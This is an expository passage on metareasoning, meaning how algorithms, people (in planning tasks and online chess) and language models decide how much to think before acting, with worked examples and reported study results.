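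Building the table also takes a lot of work. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) report in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that it often requires solving more than a thousand problems to completion beforehand, which can take days or weeks, and that any change to the method means starting again. Their program needs no table, because it fits a curve to its progress so far on the current problem and uses the curve to predict further progress. It stops when the curve predicts no improvement from continuing, after subtracting a penalty for the extra time.

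They tested it on route planning with 50 to 90 stops, and measured how much value each monitor lost by stopping at the wrong time:

| Monitor | Fitted curve | Data gathered in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Considers all later steps | 1.1 to 1.6% | 1.8 to 3.7% |
| Considers only the next step | 14 to 37% | 34 to 57% |

The fitted curve did better in both rows, but looking further ahead made a much larger difference. Route planning often has periods of little improvement, so a monitor that considers only the next step tends to stop too early. This myopic rule lost far less in the tests by Callaway and colleagues, so its harm depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

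*Learning When to Quit* (2021) applies a similar principle to robots that plan their movements. Its program learns from recorded runs when to stop, and the aim is to stop once no later time is expected to bring a better result. But comparing the present with a forecast for each later time ignores the value of being able to quit if there is no progress. Suppose each hour of thinking reduced the result's value by 60 in the example where half the problems never improve. On average, the answer would never improve by more than 50 an hour, so every later time would look worse than stopping at once. However, an agent who tried for six minutes and went on only if she saw progress would still do better than by stopping at once, by about 1.7 on average.

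### Weighing evidence for two answers

Sometimes the agent is trying to find out which of two answers is right, rather than improve a single answer. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald found an exact rule for when to stop, called the sequential probability ratio test. After each piece of evidence, the agent works out how many times more likely all the evidence so far would be if one answer were true than if the other were. She stops when this ratio rises above an upper bound or falls below a lower one.

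Suppose that a coin lands either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time, with equal chance, and she has to say which. Each head doubles the ratio in favor of the heads-biased coin and each tail halves it, so the ratio depends only on how far heads are ahead of tails. The two bounds then amount to a required lead for one side or the other. If a wrong answer costs 100 and each toss costs 1, the results are:

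| Required lead | Chance of a wrong answer | Average number of tosses | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 1.0 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 20.0% | 3.6 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 10.6 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 14.1 | 17.1 |

She should stop at a lead of four, when the ratio is 16 to 1. If she had to choose the number of tosses in advance, the best number would be 11, at an average total cost of 23.2. With a fixed number, she would need 21 tosses to reduce her chance of error to 5.9 per cent, about twice as many as the sequential test needs on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever answer is true.

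As with the simulated successes and failures in the example by Hay and colleagues, the number of tosses she has already made doesn't matter. A deadline would change this, because she would have to accept a smaller lead as time ran out.

The test requires her to know how likely each piece of evidence is under each answer. Its standard form also requires the pieces to be independent, which is a strong assumption when the evidence comes from thinking. For example, three arguments that rest on the same doubtful premise provide less evidence than three similar arguments that are independent.

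### Which option to examine first

With more than two options, the order in which the agent examines them matters too. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes this problem as opening boxes. Each box contains an unknown reward, and the searcher, called Pandora, knows the probability of each possible reward and the cost of opening the box. She opens as many as she likes, one at a time, and keeps the best reward she has found. For someone deciding what to do, opening a box could mean working out what one option is worth.

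In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 55 or 100 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, because if omega succeeds, it needn't develop alpha. The expected value of starting with omega is 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

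Weitzman's rule assigns each box a reservation price. This is the sum that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it for certain and opening the box with the same sum to fall back on. She should open the boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. Omega's reservation price is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8. For a box that contains R with probability p and is otherwise empty, and that takes no time to open, the reservation price is

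z = R − c/p

where c is the cost of opening it. A box with an even chance of 100 that costs 10 to open has a reservation price of 80. One with a 10 per cent chance of 200 that costs 5 has a reservation price of 150, so Pandora should try it first. That order gives her 51 on average, against 50 for the reverse.

Weitzman's own proof is technical. Almost forty years later, according to the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Kleinberg and colleagues found a new interpretation of the rule. It can be explained with an imaginary sponsor who pays to open the boxes and, if Pandora keeps a reward above its box's reservation price, takes the excess. The reservation prices are set so that the sponsor breaks even on average if Pandora keeps every such reward she finds, and loses money if she passes one up. So Pandora can't do better by paying for herself than she could with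 the sponsor. With the sponsor, if each box's reward is capped at its reservation price, she can't average more than the average of the highest capped reward. For the two boxes just described, that limit is 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 80 = 51, which is exactly what Weitzman's order achieves.

Each reservation price depends only on its own box, yet scoring each option separately failed in the example by Hay and colleagues. Unlike Pandora, their agent can take an option without examining it. When the agent's fallback is worth 0, the best plan is to examine the first option and, if it turns out badly, take the other one unexamined.

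Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies a version of Weitzman's problem in which Pandora can take a box without opening it. This saves the cost of opening the box, but its contents may be worse than she expected. Doval shows that the best order for opening boxes and the best rule for when to stop may then both differ from Weitzman's. This matters for deliberation because people can usually choose an option they haven't fully thought through.

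Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize". It doesn't cover boxes whose contents are related, partial inspection, fixed deadlines, uncertain costs, or new boxes that turn up during the search. The saver choosing her pension contribution faces most of these complications. When she projects the results of one contribution, she also learns a good deal about the next higher one. She can stop a projection halfway, and an adviser may suggest an option she hadn't considered.

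The other calculations require a similar amount of knowledge in advance. In all of them, the agent must already know her options or possible answers, how to value the result, and how to measure the time and effort of thinking on the same scale. She also needs a performance profile or a set of probabilities to predict what further thinking will achieve. A route planner's designer can get these from a thousand earlier runs, but the saver will retire only once, so she has no earlier retirements of her own to draw on.

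## How well people ration their thinking

People seldom have a performance profile for the problem in front of them, but they still have to decide when to stop thinking about it. Some do well while considering very few options. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 while examining 200 million positions a second. According to Callaway and colleagues, Kasparov examined about three a second. To keep the match that close, he must have chosen those positions very well, but the score doesn't show whether he could have chosen better or whether he spent the right amount of time on each move.

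To judge how well people ration their thinking, psychologists who work with resource rationality first list the mental steps a person can take and assume a penalty for each. They then compute the strategy that earns the most after subtracting the penalties, usually by solving a meta-level decision process like the one Hay and colleagues defined, and check whether people behave the same way. When people behave differently, they may be thinking badly, or the researcher may have described people's goals or limits wrongly.

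### Making thinking visible

Thinking is hard to observe. A person's final choice reveals little about it, since many trains of thought lead to the same choice, and think-aloud reports are hard to compare with a precise model. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018) introduced a task that makes thinking easier to observe by having people look up what they would otherwise have to imagine. The task resembles an older method called Mouselab, in which people click on the cells of a table to see what a gamble would pay.

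In one version, the participant moves a cartoon spider through a web. Four paths lead away from the start. Each passes through two locations and then forks to two possible endings, so there are sixteen locations and eight routes, each three moves long. Every location has a hidden payoff of −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, each equally likely. The participant can click on a location to see its payoff if she has already seen the one before it, but she has to wait three seconds before clicking again. She can stop clicking and move the spider whenever she likes. Each click counts as one step of thinking, so the record shows what she considered, in what order, and when she stopped. Even this small web allows more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks.

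Before the first click, every route is worth 0 on average. She can take a route through the location if the click shows 5 or 10, and go elsewhere if it shows a loss. The click is therefore worth (5 + 10)/4, or 3.75 points. If each click cost her more than that, she should set off without clicking.

Suppose the click shows 10. No single further click can improve her choice, because another route could at most equal this one, and the next location on this one could at worst cancel the 10. Under the myopic rule, she would therefore stop. But if she looks at the next location and then at one of the two endings, she can take that ending if it is good and the other if it isn't. This raises her average from 10 to 13.75, which is more than the two points she would lose if each click took one point off her score.

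In four experiments, researchers compared 777 people with the best strategies for tasks of this kind. The first experiment used the web just described, and its 95 participants each planned 25 routes and received a cent for every two points. On average, they scored 0.92 points less per route than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. The best strategy is mostly to continue along whichever route looks best so far. Participants did so with 81.5 per cent of their clicks, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking.

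Participants were less good at knowing when to stop. The best strategy is to stop mainly when one route is well ahead of the next best, giving less weight to how good that route is in itself. Someone who satisfices, in Simon's sense, would consider only whether the route is good enough. Participants considered both the lead and the route's own value, but gave the lead too little weight. On a standardised scale, the lead's effect on their decisions to stop was 1.68, against 4.64 for the best strategy. The effect of the route's own value was much closer, at 0.82 against 0.99.

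A model based on the best strategy best predicted the clicks of 45 participants, and models that simply follow the most promising route best predicted the clicks of 41. Following the most promising route earns nearly as much as the best strategy in this web, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people adapt their thinking to the problem or use one good habit everywhere.

The second experiment, with 298 people, addressed this by changing where the large gains and losses were. There were now four routes of five locations each, and each participant saw only one kind of web:

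| Large gains and losses | Best way to look |
|---|---|
| At the first location of each route | Compare the first locations before going further along any route |
| Anywhere | Follow whichever route looks best so far |
| At the last location of each route | Follow one route to its end before trying another |

In the third kind of web, each route had a two-in-three chance of ending in a gain of 20, and otherwise ended in a loss of 40. All other locations were worth 1 or −1. A small loss at the first location was therefore no reason to give up on a route, and participants kept going. In each web, their clicks followed the pattern that worked best there. This is better evidence that people ration their thinking sensibly, because no single habit could explain all three patterns.

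In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any location in any order. When the large payoffs were at the end, they usually looked there first. When payoffs were equally large everywhere, they preferred to work forwards from the start. They had already seen the preceding location in 92.4 per cent of their clicks, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best strategy, but this preference lost them very little. The fourth experiment replaced the web with a map on which 93 people planned a road trip, typing in city names to see hotel prices. They looked up a city out of order only 7.2 per cent of the time, but did so more often when it was more useful.

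Across these experiments, the myopic rule generally predicted people's choices poorly, and following it earned less than people could have earned. People seem to take into account that one look can lead to another.

The conditions were favorable, though. Participants knew how likely each payoff was, practised on the same kind of problem many times and saw the result at once, and everything they had looked up stayed on the screen. In daily life, people often neglect distant consequences, perhaps because they get no such practice.

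### When the cost can explain anything

A critic can object that almost any behavior is optimal if the researcher chooses the costs afterwards. In the earlier example, an answer is worth 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) after t hours of thinking, so its value grows at a rate of 50e^(−t/2) per hour. Stopping after one hour is optimal if an hour of thinking costs 30.3, and stopping after six hours is optimal if it costs 2.5. If the researcher infers the cost from the stopping time, no stopping time can count as a mistake.

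This is a problem for the click experiments. The three-second wait has no set value in points, so the researchers estimated from each participant's own clicks how many points avoiding a click was worth to her. They therefore tested whether people use their clicks well, but not whether people click the right number of times.

That is still a demanding test, because a single cost has to account for both the order of a person's clicks and her decisions to stop, over many different webs. The researchers also judged each model on problems they had not used to fit it. In seven of the eight environments, the model based on the best strategy predicted people's clicks better than combinations of simpler rules, even though those had up to nine adjustable numbers.

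The difficulty can return when the researchers explain the preference for working forwards. They suggest that people find it mentally taxing to consider events out of order. This is plausible, since we often have to imagine the way to a place to find out whether we can reach it. But a theorist who adds another source of mental effort whenever people depart from the model can never be proved wrong. The explanation would be more convincing if it also predicted something else, for example that people take longer or forget more when they have to plan backwards.

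One remedy is to set the cost beforehand, as Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) do in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* by charging participants a fee for each click. A strategy's score is its average reward minus the fees, so nobody has to infer the cost.

But the fee doesn't include the effort of deciding where to click and remembering why. Someone who clicks less than the best strategy does may therefore be acting rationally, since each click takes effort on top of the fee. Clicking more than the best strategy does is harder to justify unless she enjoys looking, because the effort is only a further reason to click less.

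### Chess players and the clock

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) found a way to measure what people lose by thinking longer, instead of assuming it. They analysed 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019. Each player has a clock that runs while she thinks, and she loses if it runs out.

They first used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much thinking would help in each position. A search one move deep stood for the player's first impression, and a search fifteen moves deep, counting both sides' moves, stood for careful thought. The benefit of thinking is how much the deep search's move improves the player's chance of winning compared with the shallow search's move. In one position, the shallow search selects taking a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that this would let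 the opponent force checkmate and that offering to exchange queens would prevent it, so thinking is very valuable there. When both searches select the same move, the benefit is zero.

In all eleven time settings, players thought longer when the benefit of doing so was greater. As the benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, which is about 1.1 per cent of the initial clock time in both cases. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players. For individual moves within a single game, however, it was weak, with a correlation of only around 0.1 to 0.2 between benefit and thinking time. Some of this weakness must come from using a computer search to approximate what a person would see, but players evidently slow down for many other reasons too.

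The measure also assumes that players already know what careful thought would reveal, in which case they would not need to think. Russek and colleagues therefore estimated the benefit a player might expect before thinking. They treated the value of each of five candidate moves as uncertain, with the shallow search's estimate as the average. Thinking then looks most useful when several moves could turn out to be the best. This expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer when the expected benefit was high, even if their first impression was right and thinking gained them nothing. The estimate still relies on some hindsight, because the researchers used the deep search to decide how uncertain each move's value was.

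For the cost, they compared how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Let V(T, U) be the chance of winning with T seconds left in a position of strength U. The cost of thinking for t seconds is then

cost = V(T, U) − V(T − t, U)

and t seconds are worth spending on a better move if the improvement in the position makes up for this loss. Since thinking times play no part in the calculation, the researchers couldn't have adjusted the cost to make players look rational. The measured cost is not perfect, because players who are short of time may also be short of ideas, and some of their losses may have nothing to do with the clock.

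Each second matters more to a player when she has fewer left, so she should think longer when there is more to gain, but less than proportionally, and longer in slower games. Average thinking times followed this pattern. To predict them from the value of each second, the researchers had to assume how long a person needs to find a better move, and they chose the scale themselves. They could therefore compare the shape of the relationship, but not the exact number of seconds. In many tasks, response times also rise ever more slowly as options multiply or choices become harder, which could explain part of the pattern even if players ignored the value of their time.

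Players adjusted less well to the time left on the clock. Given the measured disadvantage of using up time, they should speed up as their time runs down. But they were fastest at the beginning and end and slowest in between, probably in part because they had prepared their opening moves. Players also thought for different lengths of time in different settings, even when the time left, the strength of the position and the benefit of thinking were the same. They may have learned a typical pace for each setting and stuck to it.

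An economist ran a stricter test on millions of Lichess moves, comparing how much an extra second improves the current move with how much losing that second harms later moves. The players adjusted their attention less than a rational player with limited attention would have. Russek and colleagues acknowledge that Oud and colleagues in 2016 and Bhui in 2019 challenged the view that people balance accuracy against the time spent. Judging by the chess evidence, people think longer when thinking is more valuable, but they probably don't adjust enough.

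### Learning which method to use

A chess player can think longer in positions where thinking helps more, without calculating how much it helps. For example, she might slow down whenever her queen is under attack or two moves look equally good. Careful thought often helps in such positions, so her thinking time would rise with its benefit. Russek and colleagues leave open which process players use. Players are unlikely to calculate the exact value of each step of thinking, which is impractical for all but small problems. They may instead learn from experience which steps are worthwhile.

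Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, develop this idea for the choice between whole methods of solving a problem. An older theory held that people compare the costs and benefits of each method before they begin. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a complete comparison would usually take much longer than the most accurate method itself, and could lead to endless reasoning about reasoning. They propose that people learn to predict how well a method will do, and how long it will take, from features of the problem that they can see at once. In a choice between gambles, these might include the number of options and the range of possible payoffs. People then choose the method with the highest

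predicted value = expected payoff − (value of time × expected time)

Suppose someone regularly sorts piles of numbered cards. Half the piles are nearly in order and half are shuffled. Swapping neighbouring cards takes her one minute for a nearly ordered pile and twelve for a shuffled one. Dividing the pile, sorting the parts and merging them takes five minutes either way. If she learns only which method is faster on average, she will always merge, because swapping averages 6.5 minutes. If she learns to glance at the pile first, she will swap the nearly ordered piles and merge the rest, and average three minutes. She can also make a sensible choice for a pile unlike any she has sorted before.

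In some earlier theories, people learn which method works best on average. In another, they connect methods with types of problem, but they must already have sorted the problems into types. The theories therefore predict different behavior on a varied set of problems.

In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder reported an early experiment in which people quickly learned to choose between methods to suit the problem. Their choices were consistent with learning from the problem's features and inconsistent with earlier theories. Lieder and Griffiths also found that, after limited experience, people could choose the sorting method that worked best for each problem. They ran four new experiments in all, which confirmed the predictions that distinguish their theory from others. They also used it to reproduce well-known findings about decisions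 and mental arithmetic.

Several of those findings are themselves evidence for learning. In a 1988 study by Payne and colleagues, people under time pressure switched to faster and rougher methods. Rieskamp and Otto found in 2006 that people choosing repeatedly between investments learned within minutes to rely on a single attribute when it determined which investment was better, and to combine several when it didn't. Children also choose more efficient methods of arithmetic as they gain experience. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that whether a shortcut is rational depends on when people use it.

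Their theory assumes that the main drawback of a method is the time it takes, so it is easier to test than one that allows for any kind of mental burden. But it doesn't yet explain how people learn so fast. In the click experiments, participants adapted to a new kind of web within about 25 problems, although there can be billions of different states of partial knowledge about a web. The researchers think the mechanism behind this is poorly understood.

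An abrupt change in the problems could help distinguish learned habits from calculation. Someone who calculates the value of each step should adjust as soon as she hears of the change, while someone who relies on habit should continue as before for a while. Chess players seem to keep a constant pace in each time setting, which looks more like habit.

### Teaching better strategies

If a computer can find a better planning strategy than the ones people use, people might benefit from learning it. Consul and colleagues describe tutoring programs that teach the best strategy for a click task. After each click a learner makes, the program shows her what she would have done under the best strategy. It praises good clicks and makes her wait after poor ones, with longer waits for worse clicks. In earlier experiments, people learned these strategies, remembered them, and used them in new environments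 with a similar structure. Watching videos of the best strategy worked as well as practising with feedback.

These programs could handle only small problems, because the time needed to compute the best strategy grows exponentially with the number of locations. Consul and colleagues made larger problems manageable by dividing them in two. Their program first learns to choose a destination by looking only at the payoffs of possible destinations, and then learns to plan a route to it. This greatly reduced the computation without making the strategies worse.

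Teaching these strategies by demonstration significantly improved people's performance on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead, which none of the earlier approaches had done. The improvement suggests that untrained people do not plan as well as they could, at least in larger tasks. Because the task sets a fee for each click, it is harder to defend their planning by choosing a convenient cost for thinking. A defender would have to argue that the better strategy takes more mental effort than the extra points are worth.

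How far such training transfers depends on how similar the new problem is. In the environment that Consul and colleagues used most, payoffs varied more the farther away they were, so it made sense to examine destinations first. Someone who applied this habit to a problem where the first step matters most would look in the wrong place first. The evidence for transfer comes from environments with a similar structure, and using the method for decisions outside the laboratory remains a goal for future work. To compute a strategy for the saver, a program would first need a description of her options, how much their payoffs could vary, and how much time and effort she would need to examine each one.

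## How well language models ration their reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes computation to produce. It can also attempt a question several times and keep the most common answer. If it works as an agent, it can call tools that run code, open files or search the web. All of this is recorded, so researchers can count tokens, attempts and tool calls without the kind of click tasks that psychologists built to make human planning visible. These counts show how much computation the model used on each question, but not whether it helped.

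### A price for each token

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, brought the value of computation into the training of language models. An earlier method, STaR, trains a model on whatever reasoning led it to a correct answer, however long. De Sabbata and colleagues instead scored each piece of reasoning with a reward that includes a price for length:

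reward = log P(answer, given question and reasoning) − log P(answer, given question alone) − γ × (number of tokens)

Here the answer is the known correct one, P is the probability that the model gives it, and γ is the penalty per token. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised that probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty per token, γ, is 0.01 and the model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time without reasoning. If 100 tokens of reasoning raise this to 80 per cent, the gain is 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) and the penalty is 1, so the reward is 1.08. If 250 tokens raise it from 10 to 90 per cent, the gain is 2.20 and the penalty is 2.5, so the reward is −0.30. On a question that the model already gets right 90 per cent of the time, reasoning can gain at most 0.105, so using more than ten tokens makes the reward negative.

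This resembles the value of computation, but the reward comes afterwards, from someone who has the answers. A model facing a new question doesn't have them, so training has to turn scores for past reasoning into a habit, much as Lieder and Griffiths think people learn which method suits which problem. For each practice question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. The researchers discarded those with below-average rewards, trained the original model on the rest, and used the newly trained model to write the next batch. They did this five times, with up to 4,096 questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

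The method was tested on two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). The smaller model wrote 23 per cent fewer tokens than with STaR, and its accuracy score was 50.1 instead of 47.4. The larger one wrote 32 per cent fewer and scored 63.5 instead of 61.9. The reduction in tokens is clear, but the gains in accuracy are within the margin of error.

To test whether models rationed their reasoning rather than just writing less, De Sabbata and colleagues also separated the questions that a model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. The chat versions of the two models wrote almost the same amount on the easy questions as on the hard ones. After training with the token penalty, the smaller model wrote 50 per cent less on the easy questions, compared with 34 per cent less under STaR. For the larger model, both figures were 36 per cent,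 so the penalty shortened its output in general without making the cuts more selective.

The researchers set γ to 0.1 so that the penalty for using tokens and the benefit of reasoning would be of similar size. Taken literally, this penalty is steep, because ten more tokens are worthwhile only if they multiply the probability of the right answer by at least 2.7. Small changes to γ made little difference to their results, but the choice of 0.1 was not based on what a token is worth to the person waiting for the answer.

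### Choosing a length, or watching and stopping

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to make the decision explicit by beginning each response with one of three labels: NoThink, Short or Long. A correct answer under NoThink earned a reward of up to 1.3, which shrank with every token. Under Short the reward was up to 1.2 and shrank more slowly, and under Long it was 1.0 at any length. NoThink therefore gave the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, Short for those between about 800 and 3,000, and Long for longer ones.

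These rewards weren't enough, because the model could write "Short" and then reason at length anyway. So the researchers counted as wrong any NoThink answer longer than 1,024 tokens and any Short answer longer than 3,000. They also had to add a correction that kept all three labels in use. Without it, the model would choose a label with even a slight advantage more often, and that label would get more practice and more reward until the model used no other.

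On 500 competition mathematics problems outside its training data, the model's responses averaged 2,811 tokens, down from the original model's 4,796. Its accuracy was 78.2 per cent, slightly below the original's 79.6. It mostly used NoThink on the easiest problems and Long on the hardest, although it was not given their difficulty. Its responses were 76 per cent shorter than the original's on grade-school word problems, but only 12 per cent shorter on a much harder competition.

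Some of this saving comes from the extra training rather than from choosing well. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore also trained models that always used the same label. On the 500 problems, these fixed-length models would have needed 27 per cent more tokens to match the accuracy of the model that chose its label. This advantage is smaller than the headline figure, but it is a better measure of the benefit of choosing.

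An earlier attempt with two labels, Short and Long, failed on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took around 300 tokens, and when the model failed, more tokens didn't help. Because nothing distinguished the problems that deserved longer reasoning, the model settled on a single label within 50 training steps. It always chose Long without a bonus for brevity, and always chose Short when the designers set the bonus too high.

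A label chosen at the start is a fixed allocation, in the sense of Hansen and Zilberstein. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses monitoring instead. A separate controller, itself a small language model, reads the reasoning at paragraph breaks and picks one of four instructions: continue, be more concise, skip to the essential steps, or stop and answer. Only the controller is trained. Every correct attempt earns a higher reward than any wrong one, and a correct attempt earns a bonus if it is shorter than other correct attempts at the same problem. There is therefore no fixed penalty per token, but the controller can still learn to accept a slightly greater risk of error to get the bonus.

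The controller raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter reasoner used in training from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent on four sets of mathematics and science problems, while cutting the text by 47 per cent. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner that it had not been trained with, the controller cut the text by 46 per cent, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 62.1 against 62.3 per cent. The bonus does not count the computation the controller uses.

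### One budget for several questions

In all this work the model deals with one question at a time. When several questions share a token budget, how many tokens one question should get also depends on how much those tokens would help with the others.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, calculate the price from the budget. The model attempts each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and gives its most common answer, and the operator decides how many attempts it can afford on average. For a given price λ, each question receives the number of attempts that maximizes

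accuracy − λ × (number of attempts)

A computer then searches for the λ at which total computation matches the budget. In an invented example with three questions, the model gets one right 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time, however often it tries. On the third, its accuracy is 40 per cent with one attempt, 60 per cent with four and 70 per cent with sixteen. If the budget allows an average of two attempts per question, the third question should get four and the others one each. Any λ between 0.0083 and 0.067 produces this division. If the budget allows an average of six, the third question should get sixteen, which requires a λ below 0.0083.

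With DeepSeek-V3 making an average of three attempts per competition mathematics problem, this method reached 57.5 per cent accuracy. Dividing the attempts at random gave 53.4 per cent, and the best possible division would have given 58.6. But Zhai and colleagues first had to collect 48 answers to every question to learn how accuracy grows with more attempts, and a performance profile requires the same kind of advance data. They then trained a simple classifier to guess the right number of attempts for new questions from features such as question length.

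*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models can divide a budget without such help. The models took mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with the points for each question shown beside it and a single token limit for the whole exam. They could take the questions in any order, skip some or return to them later. The seven models tested were five with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

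| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens with place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of tokens with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of tokens with points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Share of questions seriously attempted | 76% | 57% | 36% |

Models mostly answered the exam questions in order and spent fewer tokens on later ones. The number of points a question was worth made little difference. Harder questions got more tokens in short exams, but this effect faded as exams grew longer. This suggests that models keep working on a hard question once they have started it, rather than setting tokens aside for it beforehand.

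Attempting few questions can be sensible if a model picks the right ones. The newspaper company in Conitzer and Sandholm's example did best by giving all its computing time to a single city. To test how well models choose, Fan and colleagues had each model solve every question alone with a very large allowance, and used the results to estimate how many points it could earn per token on each question. In one set of ten-question exams, 59 per cent of the questions attempted were among the best by this measure, the same share a random choice would give, while 76 per cent were among the earliest in the exam. About a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the large allowance, though it had no sure way of knowing this beforehand.

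Both DeepSeek-V4 models did well when the easiest questions came first and carried the most points, because working from top to bottom is then close to the best plan. Reversing the order without changing the points lowered their scores by 16 to 19 percentage points on average. Most of the smaller models scored about the same either way. Telling the models to plan their token use made the five smaller ones attempt 54 per cent of a 20-question exam instead of 40 per cent, but it didn't lead them to choose the more valuable questions. On exams of that length, every model scored lower, by 5 points on average, than when it got the questions one at a time with an equal share of the tokens for each. Some of that difference may come from having twenty questions in view at once.

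The instructions may have contributed to the result. They ended by asking the models to think through each question carefully, which is close to asking them to go through all the questions in order. The seven models included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would do better. The exam does show that a model can adjust how much it reasons to the difficulty of a question and still divide a budget badly.

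### Thinking further or trying something

An agent with tools can also stop reasoning and try something. For instance, an agent repairing a program can run the tests instead of thinking harder about whether its patch works. The same formula applies to both options, since each is worth the expected improvement in the final decision minus its downsides. But a trial can reveal facts that reasoning wouldn't, and it may be slow, expensive or impossible to undo.

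Suppose the agent's patch has a 70 per cent chance of working, and a working patch earns 100 points. A second patch would work half the time, whether or not the first does. Submitting the first patch at once earns an average of 70 points. Tests show for certain whether the first patch works, so running them and switching if it fails earns an average of 85, before any deduction for testing. Further reasoning gives the right verdict on the first patch 80 per cent of the time, and following that verdict earns an average of 73 after a 2-point deduction for the reasoning. If the deduction for testing is 5 points, the agent should test, for an average of 80. If it is 15, testing averages 70, the same as submitting at once, and the agent should reason further instead. An agent that always tests, or always reasons first, will therefore choose wrongly in one of these cases.

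*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes several recent studies of this choice. *Calibrate-Then-Act*, by Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, examines when further exploration is worthwhile for an agent under uncertainty. BATS studies planning under a limit on tool calls, and BAGEN tests whether agents can estimate the resources they still need and warn when they are likely to run out. In TicToc, agents had to consider how old their information was before deciding whether to refresh it with a tool call. According to *AgentTime*, they kept failing at this even when they had timestamps.

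*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) assigns the meta-level to a separate controller, which directs workers that do the object-level work. If the workers have produced a mathematical proof that looks sound except for one unverified step, the controller first updates a short summary of what they have established. It then lists possible next steps, such as proving the unverified step, having another worker check the argument, or starting again. The controller is not shown the remaining budget at this stage, so that it doesn't leave out good ideas that would use a lot of it. Next it weighs the options against the budget, then writes instructions for the workers and decides which earlier results they will see. The controller's model calls count against the same budget as the workers' calls, which many earlier tests of metareasoning neglected.

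The researchers compared this with a simpler agent that had the same workers but chose each action in one step, from the full history of its work. The allowance was 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 for ProgramBench, where workers rebuild a program from its documentation and can run commands and test their work. The scores are percentages, with the simpler agent first:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
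|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long chains of reasoning (LongCoT-mini) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The controller scored higher in all twelve comparisons, although some differences were tiny and there were only 30 proofs. When Gemini's proofs included a correct one and an incorrect one, the controller ranked the correct one higher 88 per cent of the time. Ranking them by the workers' own confidence put the correct one higher 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

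However, the two agents used different numbers of calls, even though their allowances were equal. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after about 216 of its 1,200 calls, while the agent with the controller used more than a thousand. The agent with the controller scored 7.8 points higher but used at least 850 more calls. Unused calls were worth nothing in this experiment, so an agent should have used its full allowance, like a decision maker with a single problem and a deadline. If each call had counted against the score, the simpler agent might have scored higher.

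Using more calls doesn't fully explain the controller's advantage. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent doubled its calls as its allowance grew, but its score rose by less than three points. The controller also uses calls that could have gone to the work itself. With an allowance of 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 with the controller and 62.7 without it. On chess problems the controller did worse even with the full allowance, and from a first look at the records, it seems to have reopened answers that were already correct. Dahal and colleagues changed the summaries, the stages and the access to memory all at once, so they can't tell which of these helped. They also didn't compare thinking with trying directly. The model weighs the controller's options in words, and nobody has checked these judgements against a calculated value of computation.

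### Keeping track of time

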